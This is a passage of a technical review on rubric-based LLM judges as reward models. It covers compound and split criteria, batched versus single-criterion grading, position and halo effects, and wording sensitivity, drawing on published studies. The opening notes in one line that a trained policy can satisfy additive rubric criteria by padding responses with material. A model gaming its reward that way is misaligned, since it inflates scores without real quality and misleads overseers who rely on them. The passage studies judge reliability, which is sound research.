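Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics, because 90.2 percent of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something. A policy can satisfy such criteria by adding material. Splitting compound criteria would not help and would give the policy a longer list of things to add.

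### Two limits of the error figures

Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidate judges with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's responses. On the medical prompts, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 82.9 percent of verdicts, with 10.3 percent false positives and 6.8 percent false negatives. These figures add up to 100, so the two error figures are shares of all verdicts, whereas the error model's a and b are the chances of error on criteria the response misses and criteria it meets, respectively.

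Converting them requires knowing how many criteria the responses met. The untrained policy earned about 29 percent of the rubric weight in one of the medical comparisons, so 30 percent is a reasonable guess. On that assumption:

| Judge (medical prompts) | False credit, share of all verdicts | False refusal, share of all verdicts | a | b | 1 − a − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 15% | 23% | 0.63 |
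| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 7% | 11% | 0.82 |

Here, GPT-4o-mini is more likely to deny credit to a response that deserves it than to give credit to one that doesn't, although it appears lenient in the published figures. False credit makes up more of its errors only because unmet criteria are much more common than met ones. None of these figures is specific to compound criteria, and they describe the policy before it had learned anything from the judge.

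The other limit is that every criterion had a positive weight. A "yes" always favored the response, so the runs cannot distinguish a judge that tends to answer yes from one that is lenient. That would require penalty criteria, including compound ones such as "recommends ibuprofen and omits the bleeding risk". A judge that answers yes when only half of that is true would be too harsh, because it would penalize a response that recommended ibuprofen with a proper warning.

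The panel can also misjudge which credits are wrong, and an expert might have accepted some that it rejected. On separate sets of responses labeled by medical and science experts, its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure that gives passes and fails equal importance. The two training judges were only four to six points apart on the same measure, with GPT-OSS-120B at about 80 and GPT-4o-mini at about 75.

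### How half credit weakens the incentive

The earlier criterion, which gives 4 points for stating the dose and warning of the interaction, illustrates how partly meeting a compound criterion affects the reward. The numbers are invented. Suppose the judge always awards the points when a response does both, never when it does neither, and 70 percent of the time when it does only one.

| The response contains | Compound, judged correctly | Compound, half-answers credited 70% of the time | Split into 2 + 2, judged correctly |
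|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| only the dose | 0 | 2.8 | 2 |
| both | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A policy that already states the dose gains 1.2 points on average by adding the warning. It would gain 2 if the author had split the criterion into two with equal points and the judge were accurate. If adding the warning lowered the response's score by 1.5 points elsewhere, perhaps on a brevity criterion, GRPO would discourage the warning under the compound criterion and encourage it under the split one.

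If a criterion is worth P points and the judge credits half-answers with probability q, answering one part earns an average of Pq points, and answering the other adds P(1 − q). As q rises, the policy has less incentive to answer both parts. The reward is also noisier than these averages suggest. When q is 0.7, a complete response outscores a half-answer only 30 percent of the time, and the two tie otherwise.

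A combined criterion can also cause problems when the judge is accurate. Suppose the policy states the dose in half of its responses and gives the warning in one of twenty, independently. Only 2.5 percent of responses do both, so 67 percent of groups of 16 contain no complete answer. Every response in those groups fails the criterion, so the criterion provides no training signal there. With separate criteria, only 44 percent of groups lack a warning, and any response that includes one gets credit for it even if it omits the dose.

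Splitting helps less if the judge is poor at checking the parts. Adding the warning then gains 2(1 − a − b), which exceeds 1.2 only if 1 − a − b exceeds 0.6. The rough estimate for GPT-4o-mini was 0.63, so splitting would barely help if the model judged the parts no better than an average criterion. It probably judges them better, since "warns of the interaction" is a simpler question than most. Splitting therefore helps most when the judge can check single facts but doesn't check every one.

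### What splitting can break

Rubric guides generally tell authors to split compound criteria. The guidance in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) calls such criteria "stacked". It recommends, for example, using two criteria to check that a response identifies George Washington as the first American president and mentions that he served two terms. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) gave their expert authors nearly the same rule, so that a pass or fail would be unambiguous.

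Washington's presidency and his two terms are separate facts, and a response that gives only one is still useful. A dose without its warning, however, may be more dangerous than no dose at all. The physician who wrote "and" may have intended the scoring in the first column of the table, which gives 0 points for one part and 4 for both. Splitting the criterion gives the dose alone 2 points and cuts the reward for adding the warning from 4 points to 2, compared with an accurate judge of the original. The more reliably a judge enforces the original all-parts rule, the more splitting weakens the incentive to include the warning.

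Splitting a criterion may also change the weights unintentionally. An even split keeps the total at 4 points, but if each label has a fixed weight, as in the rubrics Gunjal and colleagues used, each half would get the full weight. In a rubric with two essential criteria, splitting one would raise its subject's share of the reward from half to two thirds.

Some criteria test whether two parts of a response are connected, and splitting them would lose that test. For example, the sodium bicarbonate rubric has a criterion for showing the calculation and then the adjusted dose. If this were split into two criteria, a response could meet both by correctly calculating 780 milliequivalents and then recommending 150 for an unrelated reason. A third criterion could require the dose to follow from the calculation, but a judge would have to check both parts to apply it, so it would also be a compound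 criterion.

Criteria that require "at least one of the following" present the opposite problem, because they look compound but require only one thing. Suppose a criterion gives 3 points for naming at least one of three signs of bleeding. A response that names only black stools earns all 3 points. Splitting the criterion into three 1-point criteria would reduce that score to 1 and give the policy a new incentive to name all three signs.

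### Regrading the same answers

Dixit and Hosseini tested how splitting criteria affects scores. They took criteria from HealthBench Professional that used "all of the following" or "at least one of the following", divided each into equally weighted parts, and had the same judge regrade the same responses. If the judge had merely become more lenient or stricter, scores on both kinds of criteria would have moved in the same direction.

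Splitting raised the score by 18.9 percentage points in conversations with an "all of" criterion, but lowered it by 8.2 to 15.9 points, depending on the models, in those with an "at least one of" criterion. Of 219 "at least one of" criteria, 52 had a response that satisfied exactly one item, so it earned full points before the split and a fraction of them afterwards.

In the worked example, splitting *lowers* the half-answer's score, from 2.8 to 2, because the judge had been crediting it too often. The large rise for "all of" criteria means that those judges had mostly been answering no to half-answers, unless they wrongly credited many of the separate parts. They therefore seem to have enforced the all-parts rule much better than the weak judge in the Scale AI runs. They were mostly newer models, no policy had been trained to score well with them, and "all of the following" is harder to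 overlook than a plain "and" in the middle of a sentence. Which of these made the difference is unknown.

Splitting had the opposite effect on penalties, as Dixit and Hosseini had predicted. A penalty for "at least one of" several faults deducts the full amount for a single fault, and splitting reduces that to a fraction. In MentalHealthBench, where 53 percent of the "at least one of" criteria were penalties, splitting everything raised scores slightly for most models. In HealthBench Professional, where 11 percent were penalties, it lowered them. In training, a split penalty would discourage the first fault less, but it would also discourage a second.

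Splitting the criteria did not change the ranking of the six models that Dixit and Hosseini compared on HealthBench Professional. That is reassuring for leaderboards but not for training. A ranking averages over hundreds of conversations, while GRPO compares 16 responses to one prompt, where a single criterion can easily reverse the order of two responses. No clinicians judged which version of the score was better, and Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that a criterion's author may have meant exactly "all of".

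### Tests against human judgment

van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, did have human labels. They asked five models, including GPT-5 mini, to apply a 21-item checklist for reporting quality to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress. One item asked whether a paper reported the number of cases per class "for all models tested". The LLM judges often found the numbers for one or two statistical models and said yes, whereas the human experts said no. The worst item required a plot for each model. Average accuracy on it was only about 10 percent, because the judges tended to accept a single plot.

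The researchers then split the checklist item on class sizes into one about the final model and another about all the models tested, and split a similar item the same way. Agreement among the five judges and the human expert rose from 0.41 to 0.60 on a chance-corrected scale like Han and Kim's. But the researchers also dropped four items, including the one on plots, and reworded several others, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement came from splitting. Removing an item with 10 percent accuracy would raise agreement by itself.

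The study shows that a requirement can be compound without containing "and". "For all models tested" requires the judge to find every model and check each one, and the split kept that question as a separate item. Criteria with a condition or an exception are similar, because the judge must decide whether the condition applies before deciding whether the response complies. In Han and Kim's constructed cases, with criteria in English, agreement between models from different companies was 0.89 on plain criteria and 0.73 on those with a condition or an exception.

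*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested five grading methods against expert scores, and its results favor leaving the rubric whole. The simplest method gave the judge the entire rubric in one prompt and asked for one score. Another had a model break the rubric into a tree of weighted subcriteria. The table shows each method's average distance from the experts' scores as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

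| Judge | Student essays, whole rubric | Student essays, subcriteria | Harmful requests, whole rubric | Harmful requests, subcriteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 13.4 | 13.6 | 9.8 | 23.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 12.8 | 14.2 | 11.4 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 11.9 | 15.5 | 10.5 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12.9 | 16.7 | 14.6 | 25.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.6 | 18.0 | 13.3 | 38.7 |

Subcriteria did worse in all ten comparisons, although the difference for GPT-4.1 on essays was negligible. The gap was widest on harmful requests, where the experts essentially judged only whether the response had carried out the harmful behavior. Nine subcriteria probably gave points for features that mean little individually. Dev and colleagues also suspect that the subcriteria's weights, which were fitted to artificial examples, did not suit the real ones.

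Converting a holistic judgment into a checklist is different from splitting a compound criterion. The 1-to-6 essay scale records an overall impression, which an expert does not reach by adding up parts. The criterion "States the dose and warns of the interaction" already consists of two checkable claims. The RAND results are a good reason not to convert every holistic judgment into a checklist, but they don't show whether to split a checklist item that contains "and".

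Another of the five methods comes closer. Judges graded 48 biology answers against existing lists of 1 to 22 required elements per question, checking either the whole list at once or one element per call. Checking elements separately reduced Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26.3 to 15.5 percent and GPT-4o mini's from 17.5 to 14.8 percent, but raised GPT-4.1's from 12.0 to 14.4 percent. With so few answers, only the result for Haiku is reasonably clear. On a second biology task, separate checks did worse for all five judges. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in other work, where smaller judges may need more precise criteria while larger ones can manage with coarser ones. All five judges in the RAND tests are now old, so a current judge may gain even less from checking elements separately.

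### Keeping the parts connected

If splitting removes context that the judge needs, one remedy is to restore some of it. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped expert criteria from HealthBench and another benchmark under broader headings. They edited correct responses so that each violated known criteria, then asked judges to identify exactly which ones. When a response violated one criterion, Llama 3.1 405B identified only that criterion in 33.9 percent of cases when given each criterion alone, and in 37.3 percent when also given the headings above it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved from 26.8 to 30.8 percent. The headings helped in all six settings, by between half a point and four points.

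Asking the judge about a heading first, and about its individual criteria only if something seemed wrong, did not help and sometimes made results much worse. When violations fell under several headings, DeepSeek's accuracy dropped from 23.9 to 16.4 percent, because the judge missed every violation under a heading it wrongly passed. The question about the heading resembles a compound criterion, since one verdict has to cover everything under it.

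Judges can become more consistent after a criterion is split without their verdicts getting better. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) describes a procedure that divides rubrics into sub-criteria, finds the ones on which five judges disagree, and clarifies their wording. The judges agreed more with one another afterwards, but no more with humans. They may have converged on a reading that the rubric's author never intended, which is plausible when an editing model decides how to split a criterion. Measures of the rubric itself can instead make merging look better than it is. Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, found that merging criteria raised a rubric's relevance score.

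A third verdict is another way to handle half-answers. The judge prompt in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) allows "partially meets" when a response covers a requirement incompletely or too vaguely. If that verdict earned half the points, the response with only the dose would get 2 of 4, as with an even split, but the judge would still grade both requirements together and could check that the warning matched the dose. The rubric writer could also set the partial credit at 1 point, or at zero where half an answer is dangerous. This works only if the judge detects that something is missing, and a judge that passes 70 percent of half-answers may mark them as complete.

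## The order and number of criteria in one prompt

Once the acetaminophen criterion is split in two, the judge can check the dose and the warning in one prompt or in two. HealthBench uses single-criterion calls, in which each prompt contains one criterion. In a batched call, the prompt lists several criteria and the judge gives all the verdicts in one reply. Batching is cheaper, but the verdict on a criterion may then depend on its place in the list and on which other criteria are listed. Single-criterion calls avoid both effects, but the order of the answer options, such as "met" before "not met", can matter in either kind of call.

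### How the rest of the list changes a verdict

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) uses the term "rubric interference" for any change in a criterion's verdict caused by the rest of the list. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent tested for it in four ways, keeping the response and the criterion the same. They measured the effect of adding criteria by comparing the verdict from a single-criterion call with the one from the full list, and the effect of removing criteria by comparing the verdict from a long list with the one from a shorter list drawn from it. They also shuffled the list five times and padded it with criteria from unrelated conversations. The table shows how often HealthBench verdicts stayed the same.

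| Judge | Single call vs. full list | Same list, shuffled | Irrelevant criteria added | Every verdict the same, single vs. full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 8% of conversations |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 88.6% | 87.6% | 22% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 88.8% | 89.6% | 34% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 90.0% | 89.2% | 36% |

Even the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, gave fully matching verdicts for only 36 percent of conversations. A single changed verdict prevents a full match, so this figure can be low even when few verdicts change. If 11.3 percent of verdicts changed independently, only 34 to 38 percent of rubrics with eight or nine criteria would match fully. The test set was also small, at a tenth of 500 conversations, so 36 percent is about 18 of 50.

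Sampling noise cannot explain the result. When the researchers repeated the same prompt with different random seeds, every judge gave the same verdict at least 98 percent of the time. At that rate, about 83 percent of nine-criterion rubrics would get the same verdict on every criterion.

It is less clear that the neighboring criteria cause these changes. Because the judges always chose the most probable next word, repeated runs would be nearly identical even when a verdict was a close call, but any change to the prompt could flip that verdict. The results for Qwen3-32B fit this explanation, since adding a full list, shuffling it and padding it each changed 10 or 11 percent of verdicts. The length of the list hardly mattered either. On random subsets of the HealthBench criteria, Qwen3-32B agreed with its single-criterion verdicts 89.5 percent of the time in lists of two and 88.4 percent in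 lists of eight. A control with a trivial change, such as an extra line break, would have shown how many verdicts flip even when the criteria stay the same.

ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions whose criteria the judge scores on a scale, provides better evidence of real interference. Qwen3-32B's scores differed from its single-criterion scores by an average of 0.20 points in lists of two criteria and 0.36 points in lists of eight. This probably happens because the judge writes its analyses of the criteria one after another, and each can draw on the earlier ones, much as an earlier survey question can supply a standard for a later one. In ten ResearchQA samples, while Qwen3-14B was writing about the second criterion, about 17 percent of its attention (the weights with which a model draws on other parts of the text) went to its analysis of the first.

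### Training a judge to match its own single-criterion verdicts

The researchers' remedy is Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment (SARA), which trains the judge without any human labels. The judge first writes a batched evaluation, and software cuts it into one analysis per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge then reads each analysis with only that criterion in its prompt, and calculates how probable each next word would be. Training moves the judge's own probabilities, calculated with the full list in view, toward the copy's:

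$$L = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i}\sum_{t \in A_i} D\big(p_t(\text{all criteria}),\; q_t(\text{criterion } i)\big) + 0.4\, L_{\text{format}}$$

A_i is the analysis of criterion i, and A is all the analyses together. The judge's and the copy's probabilities for word t are p_t and q_t, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. L_format applies to the verdicts and layout, where the copy also sees the full list. Without L_format, the judge soon stopped producing readable output. The training prompts shuffle the criteria and sometimes include irrelevant ones.

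Agreement between single-criterion and batched verdicts rose in most cases:

| Judge | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after | ResearchQA, before | ResearchQA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.3% | 83.0% | 71.1% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 87.4% | 77.4% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 90.3% | 76.8% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 88.1% | 72.0% | 88.0% |

SARA did not help Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where the share of fully matching conversations stayed at 36 percent. The researchers suggest that this judge was already fairly consistent and that yes/no verdicts give a coarser training signal than scores. But Qwen3-14B started only slightly lower and ended higher, so chance may partly explain the result in a test this small. SARA also reduces the savings from batching, because the trained judges write more. Qwen3-32B's average reply on HealthBench grew from 466 to 762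 tokens (words or word pieces).

A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, since one that answered yes to everything would be perfectly consistent. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 fell after SARA training, from 77.3 to 73.1 percent in batched calls and from 72.9 to 70.6 percent in single-criterion calls. If GPT-4.1 is a fair guide, Qwen3-8B's batched verdicts were better than its single-criterion verdicts before training, and SARA moved them toward the worse ones. The other three judges' batched verdicts moved slightly closer to GPT-4.1's, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. GPT-4.1 is only a stronger judge, though, and nobody compared the trained judges with physicians.

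### Are single-criterion verdicts more accurate?

In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that judges who explained their verdicts were much more accurate when they graded one criterion per call than when they graded the full list. Balanced accuracy rose from 69.9 to 77.4 percent for Qwen2.5-32B and from 70.4 to 82.2 percent for GPT-4.1. However, the way the researchers chose the test items favored this result. Four judges, including GPT-4.1, graded full lists, and the researchers kept only the criteria on which the judges disagreed. The same judges then graded those criteria one at a time, and whenever all four agreed, their verdict became the correct answer in the Easy subset. GPT-4.1's single-criterion verdicts therefore helped determine the correct answers in that subset, on which GPT-4.1 scored 95.7 percent.

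On the Hard subset, where two other models settled the remaining disputes, single-criterion calls were ahead by 5.2 points for Qwen and 4.2 for GPT-4.1. Those margins could understate the advantage of single-criterion calls, because the judges had already disagreed on every Hard item when using them.

On ordinary items the advantage nearly disappears. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, ran GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both ways on 5,003 human-labeled verdicts from nine sets of material. Batching changed 24.3, 11.6 and 22.6 percent of the verdicts. Much of that was noise, since repeating an identical batched prompt changed 13.8, 7.4 and 12.1 percent on a sample. On that sample, batching changed 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points more of the verdicts than a repeat did. The two sets of runs were eight days apart, so unannounced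 updates to the models might account for some of the difference.

Yet accuracy clearly changed in only 4 of 27 comparisons, and batching improved it in two of those. Both gains were about six points, on essays by language learners that the judges scored on a scale. On the yes/no criteria from HealthBench, each judge's accuracy moved by half a point or less, although Luna and DeepSeek changed about 12 percent of their verdicts, so new errors must have roughly balanced corrections. The HealthBench conversations in that comparison had only two criteria on average, so it was a mild test of batching. But accuracy also showed no clear change on chemistry answers with about seven yes/no criteria each. Similarly, in the RAND study, checking biology answers one element at a time clearly helped only one of five judges.

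### Spillover between criteria and the human halo effect

In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike described the halo effect, in which a rater's good opinion of one quality raises their ratings of other qualities. In *Curse of Knowledge*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the same effect in LLM judges and called it criteria entanglement. They had DeepSeek-R1 rewrite stories and role-play dialogues to trigger the effect without changing their meaning. Five judges scored the original and rewritten versions of each text on several dimensions.

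The rewriting raised a story's score by at least half a point in 19 to 38 percent of cases, depending on the judge. Scores for unaltered stories rose that much in 4 to 19 percent of cases. The effect was weaker in role-play, where the ranges were 9 to 28 percent with rewriting and 4 to 15 percent without, and one judge showed no effect. The researchers think the effect was weaker there because the role-play rubric scores each dimension independently. The test is indirect, since a higher score could also mean that the rewritten story was better.

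A related experiment used role-play dialogues with up to 20 distinct faults. When the judge checked all the dimensions together, it never found more than about 15 faults, even when there were more. Checking one dimension at a time removed that limit, but the judge then reported one or two faults in dialogues that had none. With a rubric that has many penalty criteria, a judge would therefore miss some faults if it checked the criteria together, and penalize some faultless responses if it checked them one at a time.

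Ratings that rise and fall together do not prove a halo effect, because good writers tend to be good at several things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, therefore measured the correlation that remained after a statistical model had accounted for such differences. This averaged 0.26 for LLM judges and ranged from 0.00 to 0.07 for one group of trained human raters, which suggested a stronger halo in the judges. But when the judges scored the same essays on the same traits as the human raters, and the researchers fitted one model to all the ratings, the humans had the higher correlations, between 0.36 and 0.59, although their ratings had not changed. It is therefore unclear whether LLM judges have a stronger halo than people, and comparisons between separate studies are of little use.

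Spillover matters for training because it makes the error on one criterion depend on how the response does on another, and GRPO does not cancel this kind of error. Suppose a rubric gives equal weight to criteria A and B, and the judge's only mistake is false credit on B. In a batched call, it makes that mistake on 50 percent of responses that meet only A and 10 percent of those that meet neither. A response that meets neither then has an expected reward of 0.05, and one that meets only A has 0.75. Meeting A therefore adds 0.70 instead of 0.50, and meeting B as well adds only another 0.25.

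Grading each criterion in a separate call prevents one verdict from influencing the next, but it doesn't remove all halo effects. The judge still reads the whole response, so a confident, well-organized answer could earn false credit on each criterion.

### The order of the criteria and of the answers

In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of order separately in six open-weight judges. To test criterion order, they had each judge score all the criteria in a single prompt, six for stories and four for news summaries, from 1 to 5. They rotated the list so that every criterion appeared equally often in every position.

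Position affected the score in 58 of the 60 combinations of judge and criterion. The average gap between a criterion's best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points, depending on the judge and the texts, and the largest gap was 0.80. For example, Qwen3.5-9B's engagement scores for stories were about half a point above their average when that criterion came first and a quarter of a point below average when it came fourth. The patterns differed between judges, so no position is generally safe for an important criterion. These judges had to give scores without explanations, which may have made the scores more sensitive to position.

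For yes/no criteria, the best evidence on list order is the shuffling test on HealthBench, where 10 to 22 percent of verdicts changed. Those rates don't show whether a criterion does better near the top or bottom of the list.

In the other experiment, each prompt had one criterion, and Xu and colleagues changed the order of the five score descriptions. Over ten prompts, each score appeared twice in every position, so a judge unaffected by position would choose each one 20 percent of the time. On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last score listed 31.4 percent of the time and the first 11.5 percent. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, choosing it 27.8 percent of the time, while GPT-OSS-120B chose all five positions about equally often.

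They repeated this with only two options. In that case their bias measure is the difference between the two positions' shares of choices, so the favored position got between 52 and 59 percent, depending on the judge. This is the result most relevant to yes/no criteria, and it is consistent with Huang's finding that models favor either the first or the last printed answer. But it probably overstates the effect on a typical criterion, because the two options were descriptions taken from a five-point scale. Many middling texts would have fitted neither description, and position affects borderline cases most.

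*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) tested how the order of score descriptions affects agreement with people. Listing the descriptions from 5 to 1, or in random order, changed the correlation with human scores by at most about 0.03 for any of five judges. Agreement with GPT-4.1's scores was less stable. For Qwen3-8B on one small benchmark, random order lowered the correlation from 0.66 to 0.51. Each judge may also have its own preferred position when giving yes/no verdicts, but the size of these shifts doesn't carry over, because correlations on a five-point scale have no direct equivalent there.

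### Fixed and shuffled orders

With a fixed order, any advantage from being first or last goes to the same criterion every time. Suppose the judge checks the first criterion more accurately, so that the factor (1 − a − b) is 0.8 for the first criterion and 0.5 for the second. If A always comes first, meeting A has 1.6 times the influence of meeting B throughout training, despite equal weights. If the order is random, the factor averages 0.65 for both. The criterion listed first still counts for more in any one group of responses, but shuffling turns this systematic error into noise that evens out over thousands of groups. Shuffling does not remove the influence of neighboring criteria, because they are still in the prompt.

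Developers who shuffle the criteria should use the same order for every response to a prompt, for the same reason that they should use the same wording. They should also keep the answer options in the same order, because shuffling them separately for each response could turn a grader's bias toward certain positions into noise, when it would otherwise cancel out.

Averaging a response's scores over several orders also reduces the noise. In Xu and colleagues' score-description experiment, averaging over ten orders improved the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 cases and never clearly worsened it. Three orders achieved 70 percent of the total gain, while repeating one fixed order ten times achieved only 8 percent, because the judge made nearly the same error each time. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones. Li, Dou and colleagues advise against random orders, but they used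 one order at a time, which adds the noise without averaging it out.

The top-scoring of four responses also changed on 15 to 41 percent of prompts when scores were averaged over ten orders instead of taken from one fixed order. Ties could explain part of this, because averaging can separate responses that a fixed order scores equally. None of these studies used the verdicts to train a policy.

### What single-criterion calls cost

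In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, grading one criterion per call took 4.9 times as many requests, but cost only 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini and 1.2 times as much for DeepSeek. Most of the money went on the text the judges wrote, and they have to reason about and explain each verdict either way. The instructions that opened every request were also discounted for Luna and DeepSeek. With Luna, nearly every rereading of a response was charged at full price, because the criterion came before the response in the prompt and the provider could reuse only an identical opening. Putting the criterion last might save more, but the new order could also affect the verdicts.

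Luna's 5,003 verdicts cost $1.84 in single-criterion calls and $1.01 in batches. At those rates, the 2.4 million verdicts in one pass through the medical data of Gunjal and colleagues would cost roughly $880 or $490. Long responses and expensive judges raise the cost. For their Autorubric library, Rao and Callison-Burch spent $130.06 on 5,586 single-criterion verdicts about long research reports, split between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the much cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. At that price, 2.4 million verdicts would cost about $56,000.

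Averaging over three shuffled lists costs about three times as much as one batched call, so asking about each criterion separately would be cheaper for all three judges in the comparison.

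## Rewording, vagueness and strictness

Even when a judge sees only one criterion per call, its verdict may depend on which of several equivalent wordings the criterion uses. How much this matters depends partly on how often the judge is wrong anyway. On RuVerBench, Peng and colleagues' set of 2,458 human-labeled verdicts, the best judges were about as accurate as people. Their balanced accuracy was 94.7 percent on research reports and 89.4 percent on coding sessions, while human annotators averaged 94.5 and 90.5 percent against the same final labels.

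Judges may be less accurate in practice, because Peng and colleagues removed about 6 percent of the source criteria before testing the judges. These included compound criteria, matters of taste, and requirements that nobody could check, such as "most up-to-date" information without a reference date. Restoring them would lower accuracy only from 94.7 percent to about 92 percent, even if judges did no better than chance on them. But people wrote and checked the source rubrics, and rubrics written by models may contain many more such criteria.

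The leading judges erred mainly by accepting partial evidence as full compliance or by adding a requirement that was not in the criterion, such as a specific phrase. GPT-5.4 tended to add requirements when judging coding sessions but accepted near misses in reports, so a judge that is strict on one kind of material may be lenient on another.

As judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 mostly made different mistakes. Their errors overlapped by an average of 16.1 percent on reports and 20.6 percent on coding sessions, and Peng and colleagues conclude that errors depend more on the judge than on the difficulty of the criterion. But if overlap means the percentage of two judges' combined mistakes that both made, unrelated errors would overlap by only about 4 percent on reports and 7 percent on coding sessions, so some criteria seem to be hard for every judge.

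### Asking for more or less strictness

Peng and colleagues also gave six judges two alternative prompts, a flexible one that allowed equivalent wording and a strict one that required explicit and complete compliance. The table shows the percentage-point change in balanced accuracy, with the best judge of coding sessions first.

| Judge | Reports, flexible | Reports, strict | Coding, flexible | Coding, strict |
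|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | +1.8 | −4.0 | −2.5 | −9.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.3 | −2.5 | −8.1 | −1.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | +2.4 | −2.9 | −4.1 | −4.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | −0.3 | +1.0 | +1.8 | +2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.5 | −2.6 | −5.6 | +8.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.7 | +0.4 | −5.2 | +11.8 |

Kimi K2.6 is the strongest of the six judges on coding and lost 9.2 points, which doesn't fit their conclusion that weaker judges are more sensitive to the prompt. The direction of the changes is more informative. On coding sessions, the strict prompt helped the weaker judges and hurt the stronger ones, as we would expect if the weaker ones gave too much credit by default. The test used only a fifth of the benchmark, about 170 coding verdicts, so changes of a few points could be chance.

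Batching reduced accuracy more here than in the HealthBench comparison, where it had little effect. With four or five criteria per call, every judge tested became less accurate on coding sessions, often by more than ten points. On reports, the changes were small and mixed. The coding sessions averaged 49,400 tokens and the reports 7,100, so judges had much more text to search for each criterion in the coding sessions.

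Taking a majority vote over repeated calls to the same judge raised accuracy, and the gain was again larger on coding sessions. Most of the gain came within three to five votes, because voting removes only random variation.

### Rewording compared with asking again

A judge may change its verdict after a rewording simply because it is inconsistent. To isolate the effect of wording, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, also repeated each question in identical words. Across 880 items and 25 judges, they compared how often verdicts matched between two wordings, such as "factually correct" and "accurate", with how often they matched on identical repeats. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, gave matching coherence scores 79.2 percent of the time across wordings and 99.8 percent on repeats, so rewording reduced its agreement by 20.6 percentage points.

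| Task | Possible answers | Average agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| The same scores, reduced to high or low | two | 7.4 points |
| Whether a statement is factual | yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Which response is better | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 3.4 points |

On the factuality task, which is the closest to a rubric criterion, the loss ranged from 1.2 points for Gemma 4 31B to 14.0 for Magistral Small. The effect on coherence was larger, much of it because coherence has five possible answers, so a small shift can move a score to the next number.

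Bellibatlu and colleagues treat losses below two points as unimportant, a threshold they set after seeing some of the results. Allowing for similarities between models from the same company, the average loss was clearly above two points for coherence and factuality, but not for the other two tasks. They tested no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that the paired instructions meant the same thing. They had withdrawn an earlier version of the benchmark. Among other faults, one of its factuality instructions reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated every judge's disagreement.

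Subtracting the disagreement between repeated runs can make an erratic judge look stable. When DeepSeek V4 Flash was used through DeepSeek's own service, rewording lowered its agreement on coherence by only 0.2 points after this subtraction, but its scores matched only 63.0 percent of the time with identical wording. The researchers therefore excluded results where repeats matched less than 90 percent of the time.

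The measure also understates some shifts that matter for rewards. Let p be the chance of a yes under one wording and q the chance under the other. For a yes/no question, the general formula in *JudgeSense* simplifies to

$$\text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on repeats} = -(p-q)^2$$

If a rewording raises the chance that the grader answers yes from 0.70 to 0.85 on borderline responses, 15 more of every hundred such responses will receive credit, but the measured loss is only 2.25 points. GRPO does not cancel this shift if clear cases stay the same.

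### The prompt lottery

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They gave five models five wordings of each judging prompt. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.89 when they repeated an identical prompt, but averaged 0.40 across the five wordings in their results table. Their text instead gives 0.24, which may also include disagreement between models. Human annotators working from the same wordings reached 0.80.

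Some of the wordings may not be equivalent. For example, a dense paragraph can be "understandable", the criterion in one prompt, without being "clear and easy to comprehend", the criterion in another. When annotators rated whether pairs of prompts required the same task, the average rating was 76 out of 100. Models respond to such differences, which people may overlook when they grade.

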